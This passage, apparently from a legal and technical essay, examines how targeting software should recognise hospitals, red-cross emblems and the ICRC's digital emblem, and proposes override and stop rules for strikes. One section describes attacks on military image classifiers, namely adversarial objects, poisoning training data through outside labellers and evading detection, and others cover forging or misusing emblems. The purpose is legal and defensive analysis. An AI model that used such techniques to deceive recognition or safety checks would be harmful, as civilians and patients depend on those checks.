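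Article 38 may still help, because improper use of an emblem is unlawful even if it deceives no one. But an enemy might use a pattern that software classifies as a red cross but people would not recognize as one. Price suggests extending the emblem rule to such images instead of broadening the definition of perfidy. This would protect machine-readable signs without outlawing ordinary malware.

### False inputs and altered training data

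An enemy can interfere with a recognition system by altering what its sensors receive or by corrupting its training data. Kwik describes a plastic turtle, made in 2017 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90 per cent confidence, although a person would have seen only a turtle. Such errors are hard to anticipate because they need not resemble human ones. For example, Kwik writes that a model might cope with a heavy snowstorm but fail because of a bumper sticker.

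Corrupted training data can cause errors long after someone tampers with it. Developers who use public images, or hire outside contractors to label images, give strangers a chance to influence the result, and Kwik notes that even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones. The software may then treat military vehicles as protected or overlook real hospitals. An enemy might want the second result too. Just Security warns that someone could corrupt the data to provoke public condemnation of the army that uses the software.

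Armies may lawfully use many countermeasures against enemy software, as they may use smokescreens against laser-guided bombs. Kwik argues that whoever tampers with a system takes on an attacker's legal duties if they can foresee that the tampering will cause deaths or damage. The army that operates the system must still check for interference that it could reasonably foresee and identify, so enemy tampering does not excuse every failure to recognise a hospital.

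### Ten misused sites among 1,000

Designers face a dilemma even if nobody tampers with the software. If it always treats marked sites as protected, fighters can shield an ammunition store by painting an emblem on it, and more of them may do so once they notice that it works. If it gives emblems little weight, fighters gain less from misusing them, but the software will nominate real hospitals as targets.

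One apparent solution is a second program that looks for signs of misuse. Suppose that 1,000 sites display the emblem and fighters misuse it at ten of them. Suppose also that the program catches 90 per cent of the misused sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones. These rates are invented, and few real detectors are likely to do so well on such a varied problem.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
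|---|---|---|---|
| Misused sites | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine sites | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The program flags about 59 sites, of which about 50 are genuine. A flag raises the probability of misuse from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent (9/58.5). A flagged site is therefore worth a closer look, but a commander who attacked every flagged site would hit more than five genuine sites for each misused one.

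The result depends heavily on how common misuse is, which an attacker seldom knows. With the same program, the figures change as follows:

| Misused sites among 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flagged sites that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |

Even if fighters misused one site in ten, a third of the flagged sites would be genuine. After an incident like the one in Jenin, staff may also overestimate how common misuse is, because one disguised raid attracts far more attention than hundreds of hospitals working normally.

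Greater accuracy helps, but the program would have to be extremely accurate. If ten sites were misused and the program wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of genuine sites, it would still flag slightly more genuine sites than misused ones. For genuine sites to make up only about 10 per cent of those flagged, it could wrongly flag only one genuine site in 1,000.

A second check can help more if it uses different evidence. Suppose an independent source has the same error rates and is used to check only the flagged sites. This second check flags about eight misused sites (9 × 0.9 = 8.1) and two or three genuine ones (49.5 × 0.05 ≈ 2.5), so about 23 per cent of the sites flagged twice are genuine. The improvement will be much smaller if the second program analyses the same drone video as the first.

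### What a misuse flag can justify

A flag from an automated check is a good reason to investigate, for instance by finding out whether armed men at the gate are guards. Troops at a checkpoint can stop and search a suspicious ambulance. If the investigation supports the suspicion, the commander can warn the hospital.

The flag cannot justify an attack or an automatic change to the no-strike list. A site with a 15 per cent probability of misuse is still much more likely to be genuine. The program may also have flagged something that is lawful at a hospital, such as weapons taken from patients.

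A single "misuse" label also covers two cases that the law treats differently. An ammunition truck with a false red cross was never a medical vehicle, so it has no medical protection. A real hospital where fighters have stored ammunition keeps its protection until a warning has been given and ignored, as described earlier. If the software cannot distinguish between the two, staff have to treat the site as a hospital until they know more.

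Schmitt writes that even when misuse is proven, the attacker must still observe proportionality, take precautions and avoid interfering unnecessarily with medical care. The commander would therefore still have to decide whether an attack met these requirements, even if a detector identified misuse correctly every time.

Soldiers who come under fire from a marked vehicle have direct evidence of a hostile act, so they have little use for a misuse score. Software is more likely to influence planned attacks, where staff usually have time to investigate.

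### Whether misuse makes emblem recognition pointless

Software should still be taught to recognise emblems that an enemy can copy because, under the law, one side's violation does not release the other from its duties. Schmitt, who is sceptical of the charges against Israel, applies this principle to Hamas's violations in the same article. Just Security makes the same point about targeting software, writing that an enemy's crimes do not remove the obligation to protect civilians. Patients in a hospital are not responsible for fighters elsewhere who paint a red cross on a truck.

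The emblem is also stronger evidence than the objection implies. In the example above, 990 of the 1,000 marked sites are genuine, so a red cross is a very strong sign of a medical site. It would be worthless only if military sites were as likely to display it as medical sites are. Software that ignored emblems to avoid errors at the ten falsely marked sites would also lose this information about the 990 genuine ones.

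A stronger version of the objection is that if an army's software reliably holds fire at an emblem, the enemy may copy it more often, and the army's own soldiers may die as a result. The Lieber Institute's article on machine deception treats this danger as serious, because a trick that fools the software in one vehicle can fool it across a whole fleet. The danger is a reason to investigate suspicious emblems and punish their misuse, but not to stop recognising emblems, which would shift the danger from the army's soldiers to patients and medical staff.

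When the ICRC proposed a digital emblem for computer systems, critics feared that attackers would use it to disguise their own operations or to find vulnerable hospitals. According to SecurityWeek's *Red Cross Eyes Digital Emblem for Cyberspace Protection*, the ICRC concluded after consultations that the benefits outweighed the risks. Cryptographic authentication can make a digital emblem much harder to forge than a painted one, but it cannot show whether fighters have moved into a genuine hospital.

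## Machine-readable signals and the ICRC digital emblem

Since 1977, the law has provided light, radio and radar signals for medical aircraft, ships and vehicles, in addition to painted emblems. The ICRC is now developing a digital emblem, an authenticated machine-readable sign that a device, network or service is protected under the law of armed conflict. The ICRC intends it for hospital computers, not buildings, but engineers have proposed similar signals that weapons could read.

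### Blue lights, radio messages and radar codes

Annex I to Additional Protocol I sets out the older signals. The current version has been in force since 1 March 1994 and is printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996).

Medical aircraft may identify themselves with a flashing blue light, which no other aircraft may use. The recommended rate is 60 to 100 flashes a minute. The annex defines the shade of blue by its x and y coordinates on a standard colour chart, with y at most 0.065 + 0.805x and at most 0.400 − x, and x at most 0.133 + 0.600y. A light at x = 0.15 and y = 0.10 meets all three conditions, so software with a calibrated colour sensor could check the signal. On the road, a blue light is weaker evidence of medical status. Ambulances should show one, but police cars and fire engines may too, unless the warring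 parties have agreed to reserve it for medical vehicles.

The radio signal begins with the international urgency call ("pan-pan" in speech) and a distinctive medical signal. The crew then gives, in English, its call sign, position, number and type of vehicles, route and expected times. A targeting cell could use these details to keep a convoy off its target list, but only if someone is listening on the right frequency and enters them. The broadcast also reveals the route to anyone else who is listening.

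When a secondary surveillance radar, the type that air traffic controllers use, sends a query, the transponder on an aircraft or ship automatically replies with a code. The authorities should assign this code to the aircraft or ship and notify all parties to the conflict. In the common mode 3/A, the code has four digits, each from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 codes. The reply contains no proof of identity, so an enemy who learns the code can transmit it too. Hospital ships can also identify themselves to submarines by sending the letters YYY and their call sign underwater in Morse code.

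Some medical ships and aircraft use these signals today to supplement the emblem, according to *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, a 2026 article by ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati. The ICRC's *Manual for the use of technical means of identification by hospital ships* (1995) explains the techniques to naval and air force commanders, but using the signals is optional. The original 1977 annex called a visual signal the best way to identify a medical aircraft. Sweden rejected the 1993 wording on lights and radio, partly because blue glass domes, heated from inside and chilled by the air at high altitude, had shattered in field experiments.

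These rules do little for buildings. Medical units may use the signals, but the technical provisions deal with aircraft, ships and vehicles. Even an ambulance needs a special agreement between the parties to use a similar electronic system. The annex also invites states to agree on new signals as technology develops, which is one possible legal route for the digital emblem.

### What a sign for hospital computers has to do

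Cyber operations against hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic forced doctors and nurses to go back to pen and paper. In 2022 the ICRC discovered that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people. D'Cunha and Vignati point out that deleting a hospital's patient data in an armed conflict already violates the law. But a military cyber unit that wants to comply sees only network addresses and software, which may not show that a server belongs to a hospital.

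The digital emblem will work only if people planning attacks choose to look for it. *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (Linker, Basin and colleagues, 2024) and *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) explain that most of the requirements follow from this. The last requirement in the table came from the ICRC's own consultations.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Attackers would ignore emblems if military servers could display false ones. |
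| Covert inspection | If a check alerted the target, an enemy could use the emblem as an intrusion alarm, and attackers would avoid checking. |
| No central authority | The law leaves it to states and other parties to a conflict to authorise use of the emblem. |
| Accountability | Misuse is easier without a central gatekeeper, so investigators need proof of who issued an emblem. |
| Removability | An emblem can attract attacks, so its holder must be able to take it down when the risk outweighs the benefit. |
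| Verifiable absence | Most military servers will simply have no emblem, and a cyber unit must be able to establish that. |
| Low cost and simple upkeep | Hospitals in war zones have little money and few technicians. |

Covert inspection makes it harder to investigate an attack afterwards. A hospital may be able to prove that its emblem was available at the time, but not that the attacker checked it, because the design is meant to hide checks from the hospital. Only the attacker could keep a record of them.

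### Issuers, authorities and validators

After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Felix Linker and David Basin developed it at ETH Zurich. The rival proposal came from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

ADEM relies on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key uses it to sign a statement, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single character of the statement, the check fails.

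*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a draft, gives the technical details. An issuer, such as a hospital, signs emblems for its own computers. An authority, such as a state, signs an endorsement confirming that a particular public key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. A validator, typically a military cyber unit, checks both the emblems and the endorsement.

### A hospital server, from issue to withdrawal

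In this invented example, a hospital keeps its patient records on a server with its own domain name, the readable name other computers use to find it. The hospital must first make sure the server has only medical uses. If the town's police keep their e-mail there, either the e-mail or the records must move, because ADEM does not cover mixed use.

The hospital creates a main key, called a root key, and obtains an ordinary web certificate that contains the key's fingerprint. The certificate appears in public logs, so the hospital can't later deny having used the key or show different keys to different people.

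On 1 January the health ministry signs an endorsement of the hospital's root key, valid until the end of the year. The ministry limits the hospital to names within its own domain and to emblems that last at most 30 days. The hospital then uses the root key to endorse a working key for everyday use, so it can keep the root key offline.

On 1 March the hospital signs an emblem with the working key. The signed text contains the server's name, the hospital's identity, the time of issue, the start and end of validity, and the emblem's protective purpose. The emblem expires 30 days later, on 31 March. An emblem that expired on 5 April would exceed the ministry's limit and fail the check. The sample emblem in Linker's specification lasts about 31 days.

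The hospital publishes the emblem and each endorsement as separate text records under the server's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Linker's *ADEM* (2026), a companion draft, describes this method.

In early March a military cyber unit comes across the server while mapping a network. It requests the text records for the server's name, and its software checks the following:

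1. Every signature is correct, the chain from the root key to the emblem is complete, nothing has expired, and the emblem respects all the restrictions.
2. The web certificate for the root key is in the public logs and nobody has revoked it.
3. An outside authority has endorsed the root key.
4. The unit already trusts that authority's key.

Checking an emblem can give eight possible results, from "unsigned" and "invalid" up to "endorsed, trusted". A unit on the other side in the war may not trust the enemy's health ministry, in which case the result is "endorsed, untrusted" even though the emblem is genuine. Linker lets each validator decide which keys to trust. His draft counts any result except "invalid" as marking the server, but strongly advises against accepting an emblem backed only by an unknown key. The armed forces would have to decide what their software does in such cases, but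 the hospital is legally protected whatever they decide.

The hospital may later withdraw the emblem by deleting the DNS records, for example because it fears that criminals are searching for marked servers. However, the cyber unit may have saved a copy of them.

| Date | Event | New lookup | Copy saved in early March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Hospital publishes the emblem | Valid emblem | None yet |
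| 10 March | Hospital deletes the emblem | No emblem | Still valid |
| 31 March | Emblem expires | No emblem | Expired, but still shows that the server was once marked |
| 5 April | Hospital publishes a new emblem | Valid emblem | Expired |

The saved copy still passes the check for 21 days after the withdrawal. Emblems with a shorter validity period would reduce this time but require more frequent renewal, and a hospital under siege could easily miss a deadline. The saved copy is also a problem for removability, because Fainchtein and colleagues consider an emblem removed only if nobody can find out that the server ever had one. Expiry is therefore not enough. They allow exceptions, but each design must specify them.

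### How secret a DNS lookup is

In 2024 Linker and colleagues reasoned that an attacker can check for an emblem covertly only if the server sends it unprompted. With DNS, the attacker has to request it. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that some parties may notice a lookup, provided, for example, that the person checking is hidden among enough other people.

Whether a DNS request reveals an interest in emblems depends partly on the type of record requested. Many programs request ordinary text records for unrelated reasons, such as checking e-mail, so a request for one need not reveal that interest. *DIEM Architecture Example* (Jensen, 2026), another draft, gives the emblem its own record type. A request for that type would be easier to recognise, and whoever runs the hospital's name server might see it. The security section of Linker's DNS draft is still empty.

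### From the 2022 report to the second phase

The ICRC started the digital emblem project in 2020 with Johns Hopkins and the Centre for Cyber Trust, a joint venture of ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn. ITMO University in St Petersburg joined later (ICRC, 2022). Over three months, the ICRC and the Australian Red Cross consulted 44 experts from 16 countries, including former cyber operators and hospital IT specialists. *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues, 2022), published on 3 November, reports that most of the experts thought the benefits would probably outweigh the risks.

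On 31 October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes the states party to the Geneva Conventions, adopted Resolution 2 by consensus. The resolution encourages the ICRC to keep consulting states and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations about the digital emblem. It gives political support for further work but does not require any state to recognise an emblem.

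A few weeks later the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, endorsed a pledge to support the project. In the *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge*, the companies also promise that their products will comply with the law of armed conflict. Their help matters because many hospitals and aid organisations rely on these companies' services.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on digital emblems in May 2025. According to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem) Internet Drafts*, the group must complete three documents in a fixed order. The document list on the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* shows the group's progress.

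| Document | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use cases and requirements | Third revision published on 6 July 2026, still a working draft |
| Architecture | Only proposals by individual members |
| Protocol for finding and checking emblems through DNS | ADEM drafts of January 2026, also individual proposals, due to expire on 19 July |

The group planned to adopt a first draft by July 2025 and hold the final round of comments on it in November 2025, but it missed both milestones. The first version under the group's name appeared on 4 November 2025, with a placeholder instead of a summary, and was still a working draft eight months later. The architecture is at an earlier stage, and the security section of Jensen's example breaks off mid-sentence. The expiry of the ADEM drafts is less significant than it seems, because every such draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

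The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, is preparing a technical report for January 2028. It will describe the technical work and suggest how the ITU and the IETF can cooperate, but it won't be a standard. The entry in the ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* (2025) lists the ICRC, Saudi Arabia, Broadcom and Microsoft as supporters. Governments are members of the ITU, so its backing could give the IETF's work more diplomatic weight.

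The ICRC launched the second phase of its digital emblem project on 9 July 2026 at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva. Several national Red Cross societies had already tested a prototype, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, but further testing will take several years and nobody knows yet what the emblem will cost. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) names Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the ITU, Microsoft, and the British and Australian Red Cross among the partners.

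States would also have to write the emblem into the law, by amending Annex I or by negotiating a fourth Additional Protocol. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that the existing rules on emblems, including the duty to punish misuse, would then apply fully to the digital version. Amending Annex I would be quicker, but the annex is part of Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined.

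### What the emblem leaves unmarked

An ADEM emblem contains the name or network address of a computer, not the coordinates of a building. A hospital's server may be in another city or country, so targeting software could not map hospitals from digital emblems even if it read every one on the internet. The emblem would not have prevented the attack in Kunduz, where the military already had the hospital's correct location, or the one in Minab, where the building was a school.

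A digital red cross may also be unsuitable for the many medical charities that use their own logos. Fainchtein and colleagues suggest that future standards could cover these charities, as well as schools and care homes. The IETF group defines "asset" to include physical places and objects, but its charter currently covers only assets with an internet domain name and excludes signals that a device reads at close range, such as QR codes and Bluetooth.

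Shared computers are a more immediate problem. If a cloud company stores a hospital's records on the same machines as other customers' data, an emblem for the whole machine would also cover unprotected data. Rodenhäuser and colleagues wanted a way to mark protected data in the cloud, but ADEM still requires a server or service with only protected uses. Hospitals also cannot change the software on some medical devices to add an emblem, but they could mark the whole network the devices are on if it has no other use.

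The emblem is mainly useful against attackers who want to obey the law or fear the consequences of breaking it. It doesn't block attacks, and Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* stresses that it neither replaces cybersecurity nor creates new legal protection. Stéphane Duguin, who runs Protect.ngo, a Geneva foundation formerly called the CyberPeace Institute, told Swissinfo that aid organisations face both state attackers and criminals who extort ransoms indiscriminately.

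### Signals that a weapon could read

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes fitting hospitals with transmitters that autonomous weapons can detect. A weapon would receive a radar signal from the hospital, determine its own position by GPS, work out where the signal came from, and check whether a database lists a protected site at that location. It would then send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag replied, the weapon would stop the attack and leave the area. In unclear cases, such as when the database is unreachable, a human could decide.

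The last step leaves the least time. Hinck and colleagues give rough ranges of 100 kilometres for one common radar band and a few metres to 2 kilometres for radio tags. The table converts these distances into time for a missile flying at 250 metres per second (about 900 km/h) and includes a case in which the curve of the Earth blocks the radar signal. For a missile 50 metres above the ground and a transmitter on a 10-metre mast, the radio horizon is about 4.12 × (√50 + √10) ≈ 42 kilometres.

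| Signal | Distance at first contact | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, rough maximum | 100 km | 6 min 40 s |
| Radar, low-flying missile | 42 km | 2 min 48 s |
| Radio tag, long-range type | 2 km | 8 s |
| Radio tag, short-range type | 10 m | 0.04 s |

Of the two, only the radar signal could leave time to ask a human, so a design that waits for the tag's reply before stopping loses most of the warning the radar provided.

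Authentication is also harder with a small tag, because a standard digital certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and a passive tag holds about one. Engineers would have to shorten the certificate. The enemy may also jam the radar signal or GPS, which removes the hospital's protection if the weapon is allowed to attack when it receives no signal. The database, like any no-strike list, can be incomplete. If a hospital is missing from it, the weapon would receive the hospital's signal but could not confirm it.

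Every army would have to install the receivers, and Hinck and colleagues propose retiring older weapons that cannot be fitted with them. They also warn that a state could switch the feature off and blame a software fault.

For people, they suggest the reverse, putting a tag on every portable weapon so that an attacking system spares anyone without a tag. This seems unworkable because soldiers would be carrying a device that helps enemy weapons find them, and they could gain protection by removing it.

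Decision-support software is an easier place to start because it often has hours instead of seconds, a network connection and a person who can investigate. Devitt and colleagues propose connecting it to the Whiteflag protocol, a set of standard digital messages for conflicts and disasters. Parties would send the messages over a blockchain, a shared record stored on many computers and very hard to alter. In the list of message types they reproduce, hospitals and humanitarian convoys are among the "protective signs". Schools are listed under "infrastructure signs", together with roads and power plants, so software that responded only to protective signs would miss every school.

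Hinck and colleagues consider blockchains too complex and prefer a central, neutral authority such as the ICRC. The ICRC rejects that role for the digital emblem because the law leaves each party to authorise its use. A central register would be easier for software to query, but a state at war may be unwilling to let an outside body decide which of its hospitals may use the emblem. With either system, a signature on a hospital's coordinates would prove who sent them but not that they were correct.

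### Whether emblems expose soft targets

Attackers could search the internet for digital emblems and use the results as a list of hospitals to target. Rodenhäuser and colleagues argue that skilled attackers, and even many less skilled ones, can already identify hospitals online, so the emblem may add little for them. They concede that it could help the least capable attackers, who would otherwise not find these targets. Fainchtein and colleagues also warn that displaying an emblem may sometimes make an attack more likely.

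In response, Gisel told Swissinfo that when states adopted the red cross in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more attacks, but the opposite happened. The comparison with the digital emblem is encouraging but not very strong, because an attacker in 1864 had to be near the ambulance, while a criminal today can search thousands of servers on another continent in an afternoon.

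The option to remove the emblem is a better reply, since each hospital could weigh the danger for itself. A hospital might display the emblem if it mainly fears a foreign army, and leave it off if it mainly fears ransom gangs. But removing the emblem does not take a hospital off a list that an attacker has already compiled.

### Whether someone can forge an emblem

Nobody can produce a valid signature without the right key. Copying the hospital's emblem to a military server does not work either, because the signed text names the hospital's server. Linker and colleagues report that formal proofs support ADEM's security.

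*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) describes how a dishonest administrator could use a hospital's marked server as a relay, so that traffic from military computers appears to come from the hospital. The paper proposes an emblem that the device generates afresh to prove its protected status, without relying on the administrator's software or network. This would make cheating harder, but it could not stop the administrator from using a correctly marked medical computer for military work.

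A dishonest state could also endorse a military network as a hospital's, since it decides which organisations to endorse, and all the signatures would still be valid. Linker and colleagues give the example of a government that marks the equipment it uses to censor the internet. They suggest that validators also watch whether a marked server behaves like a medical server. Unlike a painted cross, the signature identifies who vouched for the server, but a government's own courts may be unwilling to prosecute it for misuse.

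## Design rules for stopping at protected sites

A hospital's no-strike listing, red cross and valid signal protect it only if the targeting software responds to them. Designers can build in a warning, a stop that someone can override, or a stop that nobody can override. These responses differ mainly in what happens if no one reacts.

### Warnings and stops

A warning shows a message on the screen but lets the nomination move on unless someone intervenes. A stop with an override holds the nomination until a named person with the necessary authority records a reason for releasing it. A stop without an override gives users no way to release the nomination.

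The table assumes that both kinds of stop treat a failed search of the no-strike list as a reason to hold the nomination.

| Situation | Warning | Stop with an override | Stop without an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list omits a school | Nothing appears | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| The list still shows a clinic that has moved out | Staff can carry on at once | Someone checks the building and releases the nomination | The attack waits until the command deletes the entry |
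| A hospital has lost its protection | Staff can carry on, even if nobody warned the hospital | The authorised person must record the warning and the response to it | A lawful attack waits until the command formally changes the hospital's status |
| The network is down | The warning may not appear, which can look like an all-clear | Someone with other evidence can release the nomination | Every nomination waits for the connection to return |

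For most decision support, a stop with an override is the best of the three options. Warnings are easy to ignore. Before the Minab strike, according to CNN's sources, commanders bypassed indications that Iranian entries needed updating. A stop with an override would still have allowed them to go ahead, but someone would have had to record a name and a reason.

The person who releases the nomination should not be the one who proposed it. American rules already reserve most changes to a listed site's status for the regional commander or a representative, and software can enforce this. Troops taking fire from a listed building cannot wait for a distant headquarters, so their commander needs a faster override, with a review afterwards.

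A stop without an override makes sense where no reason could justify overriding it. For example, software could refuse to release a hospital as a target while the warning field is empty. Staff could still enter something false, but they would then be falsifying a record.

The screen also has to make clear what has stopped and why. Crootof cites the 2017 accident in which a confusing navigation interface misled the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain and ten sailors died.

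### Six rules and the failures they address

An empty search result can mean that no hospital is nearby or that the search never ran. Software should distinguish between the two and treat missing data as a reason to stop. The gunship over Kunduz had no copy of the no-strike list, and the crew could fire anyway. Software should also stop if a record does not show the building's current use or when that use was last observed. Designers should keep the required fields few, because requiring every possible field would stop almost every strike in a country with poor records.

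Records also need an expiry date, counted from the last observation of the building's use. If copying or editing a record reset that date, a ten-year-old observation could look new. If a share c of buildings changes use each year and a command wants no more than a share e of its records to be wrong, records must expire after ln(1 − e)/ln(1 − c) years. For an error limit of 2 per cent, that is about two years if 1 per cent of buildings change use each year. It is about six months if 4 per cent do, perhaps because displaced families and charities are moving into empty buildings.

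Attacks on a site should stop when the record listing it as a military target expires, but a hospital whose record expires should stay on the no-strike list until someone has checked it. Checking the records is manageable in peacetime. A command that renewed 10,000 fixed targets once a year would check about 27 a day, which would keep two analysts busy at half an hour per target.

The whole check has to run again just before firing, using the weapon's actual aim point. In Kunduz, the gunship aimed at the wrong place even though the requested coordinates were correct.

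This last check becomes more important as the steps between approval and firing disappear. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir's software can connect sensor to weapon once a human operator has approved a target. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets over a phone or tablet link. If approval leads straight to firing, the check must be part of that connection, because nobody may have a chance to consult the no-strike list afterwards. For a long-range missile, even a check at launch may come too early. A missile flying at 250 metres per second takes about 67 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres, and a school that was empty at launch could fill with children in that time.

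Corrections should go to every database that describes the site, and to any war plan that has copied the old entry. The 2019 note about the Minab school was never passed on in this way. Each database should confirm receipt, and the site should stay on hold until all of them have. Staff must copy corrections by hand into unconnected databases. Automatic distribution also spreads false corrections, so a change from "protected" to "military" should wait for confirmation, but the reverse can take effect at once.

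A second source is useful only if it does not derive from the first. To check this, software needs a record of which original observation each report relies on, and it should not count a report of unknown origin as a second source.

Independent evidence about the school in Minab was public. Brian Hudson notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that it had a website and had posted photographs of pupils. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. A school on the map would be a good reason to doubt a military label, but its absence would not confirm the label, because maps are incomplete.

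Comparing old and new satellite images would also have helped. Albergotti writes that without this comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Analysts cannot compare every image by hand. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software therefore has to make the first comparison, and it can start with the buildings on target lists.

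A targeting system should stop an attack if it detects an emblem, but it should never treat the lack of one as permission to attack. Suppose a building has a 5 per cent chance of being a hospital, only 30 per cent of hospitals in the area display an emblem that the sensor can read, and other buildings never display one. If the software finds no emblem, the chance that the building is a hospital falls only to about 3.6 per cent (odds of 5/95 × 0.7), but a reviewer may read "no emblem detected" as clearance.

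Recognition systems also miss familiar things that look odd. Crootof describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise them. Several turned somersaults, while others hid under a cardboard box. The Marines were trying to escape detection, but medical staff could hide their emblem by accident if they stretched a tarpaulin over a marked tent.

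### The combined check

The rules fit into one short procedure, written here as pseudocode:

```
check(target, aim_point):
    reasons = empty list

    search the no-strike list around aim_point
    if the search failed or the copy of the list has expired:
        add "list not checked"
    if aim_point is inside a listed site:
        add "listed site at aim point"
    if a listed site is nearby but missing from the damage estimate:
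        add "nearby site not assessed"

    if aim_point does not match the approved target:
        add "aim point has moved"

    if current use is blank or its last observation has expired:
        add "no current evidence of military use"
    if fewer than 2 independent sources show military use:
        add "no second source"
    if databases disagree or have not confirmed a correction:
        add "records in conflict"

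    if the software detects an emblem or medical signal:
        add "emblem or signal"
    # If it detects none, change nothing.

    for each reason in reasons:
        if no valid override covers this reason, target and aim_point:
            return STOP and show all reasons
    return CONTINUE
```

The software should run this check at nomination, at approval and just before firing. A CONTINUE result only sends the nomination to the next human step and does not mean that the attack is lawful.

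A valid override names the authorised person, gives the evidence and expires after a set time. For a hospital, it also records the warning and the response. Each override covers one aim point and lapses if the crew aims somewhere else.

The procedure stops an attack if a listed site is at the aim point, but a nearby listed site stops it only if the damage estimate has left that site out. Once the crew at Kunduz aimed at the hospital, the procedure would have returned "listed site at aim point" and "aim point has moved". Even without a copy of the list, it would have returned "list not checked" and stopped the attack.

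A vehicle has no fixed record, so staff would have to supply current evidence about that particular vehicle.

### Kunduz, Minab and Kabul

The table applies each rule to the three American strikes, assuming that people respected the stop.

| Rule | Kunduz, 2015 | Minab, 2026 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data is a reason to stop | Yes, before firing, because the crew had no list | Probably not, because the record was false rather than empty | Perhaps, before approval, if the rule required the driver's identity |
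| Records expire | No, the hospital's record was correct | Yes, at nomination | No, the team was watching live video |
| Repeat the check before firing | Yes, when the crew aimed at the hospital | Not if it searched the same false record | Not through the list, but a fresh look at the video might have shown the child |
| Send corrections to every database | No | Yes, before nomination | No |
| Require an independent second source | Perhaps, before firing, because the targeting system contradicted the description | Yes, at vetting | Probably, before approval, if it had to link this car to the plot |
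| Stop at an emblem | No, the crew could not readily see one in the dark | No, ordinary schools may not display one | No, nothing suggests that the car had one |

The emblem rule would not have interrupted any of these strikes. It is more useful for clearly marked ambulances and hospitals, if the sensor can show the marking.

An independent second source is the only measure that might have helped in all three cases, but it can take the longest to obtain. In Kabul, the hardest case, commanders feared another bombing within hours, so someone might well have overridden the stop for a sincere but mistaken reason.

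### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose building a veto into the weapon. People would still choose the target, but the weapon would abandon the attack if its software detected an unexpected protected object or behaviour in the target area, such as a red cross or a sign of surrender. Programmers could also load it with the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites. Galliott and Scholz call this "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, because it only blocks forbidden attacks and is never used to decide that an attack is right.

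Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI, which would rely on a short list of fixed prohibitions, with "maximally-just" AI, which would judge the full range of what is ethically permissible. Their main example of maximally-just AI is the "ethical governor" developed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. It uses formal logic to test each proposed lethal action against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, including proportionality. Galliott and Scholz think that such complex reasoning creates more opportunities for fatal errors, especially when interests conflict. They argue that armed forces have a moral duty to develop MinAI now, whereas maximally-just AI may be beneficial in some circumstances but is not required.

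The article presents a conceptual model but no prototype results. Scholz later worked on the 2021 demonstration of emblem recognition at a mobile military hospital, but that demonstration did not test a weapon's veto.

The veto responds only to unexpected signs, because enemies may paint a red cross on an ammunition store. If staff already know about the cross and have judged it false, the veto does not apply. Galliott and Scholz add that staff could compare suspicious sites with the Red Cross's information and that the weapon would log each decision for later review. The restriction resolves much of the objection about deception, but it also weakens the veto, because staff who wrongly decide that a real hospital is misusing its emblem switch off its protection before launch. That decision is in effect an early override, so it needs a named person and a recorded reason, as other overrides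 do.

Galliott and Scholz also consider enemies who damage the weapon's sensors. They reply that people at a protected site would not be expected to do this in self-defence, so the veto is not needed there. An enemy who did it to cause a humanitarian disaster would be committing a crime, and could succeed only if the attacker had already neglected the target's legal status. This is their weakest reply, because the veto is meant to catch that neglect. Fighters near a hospital might also jam an incoming weapon to protect themselves, and so prevent it from recognising the hospital.

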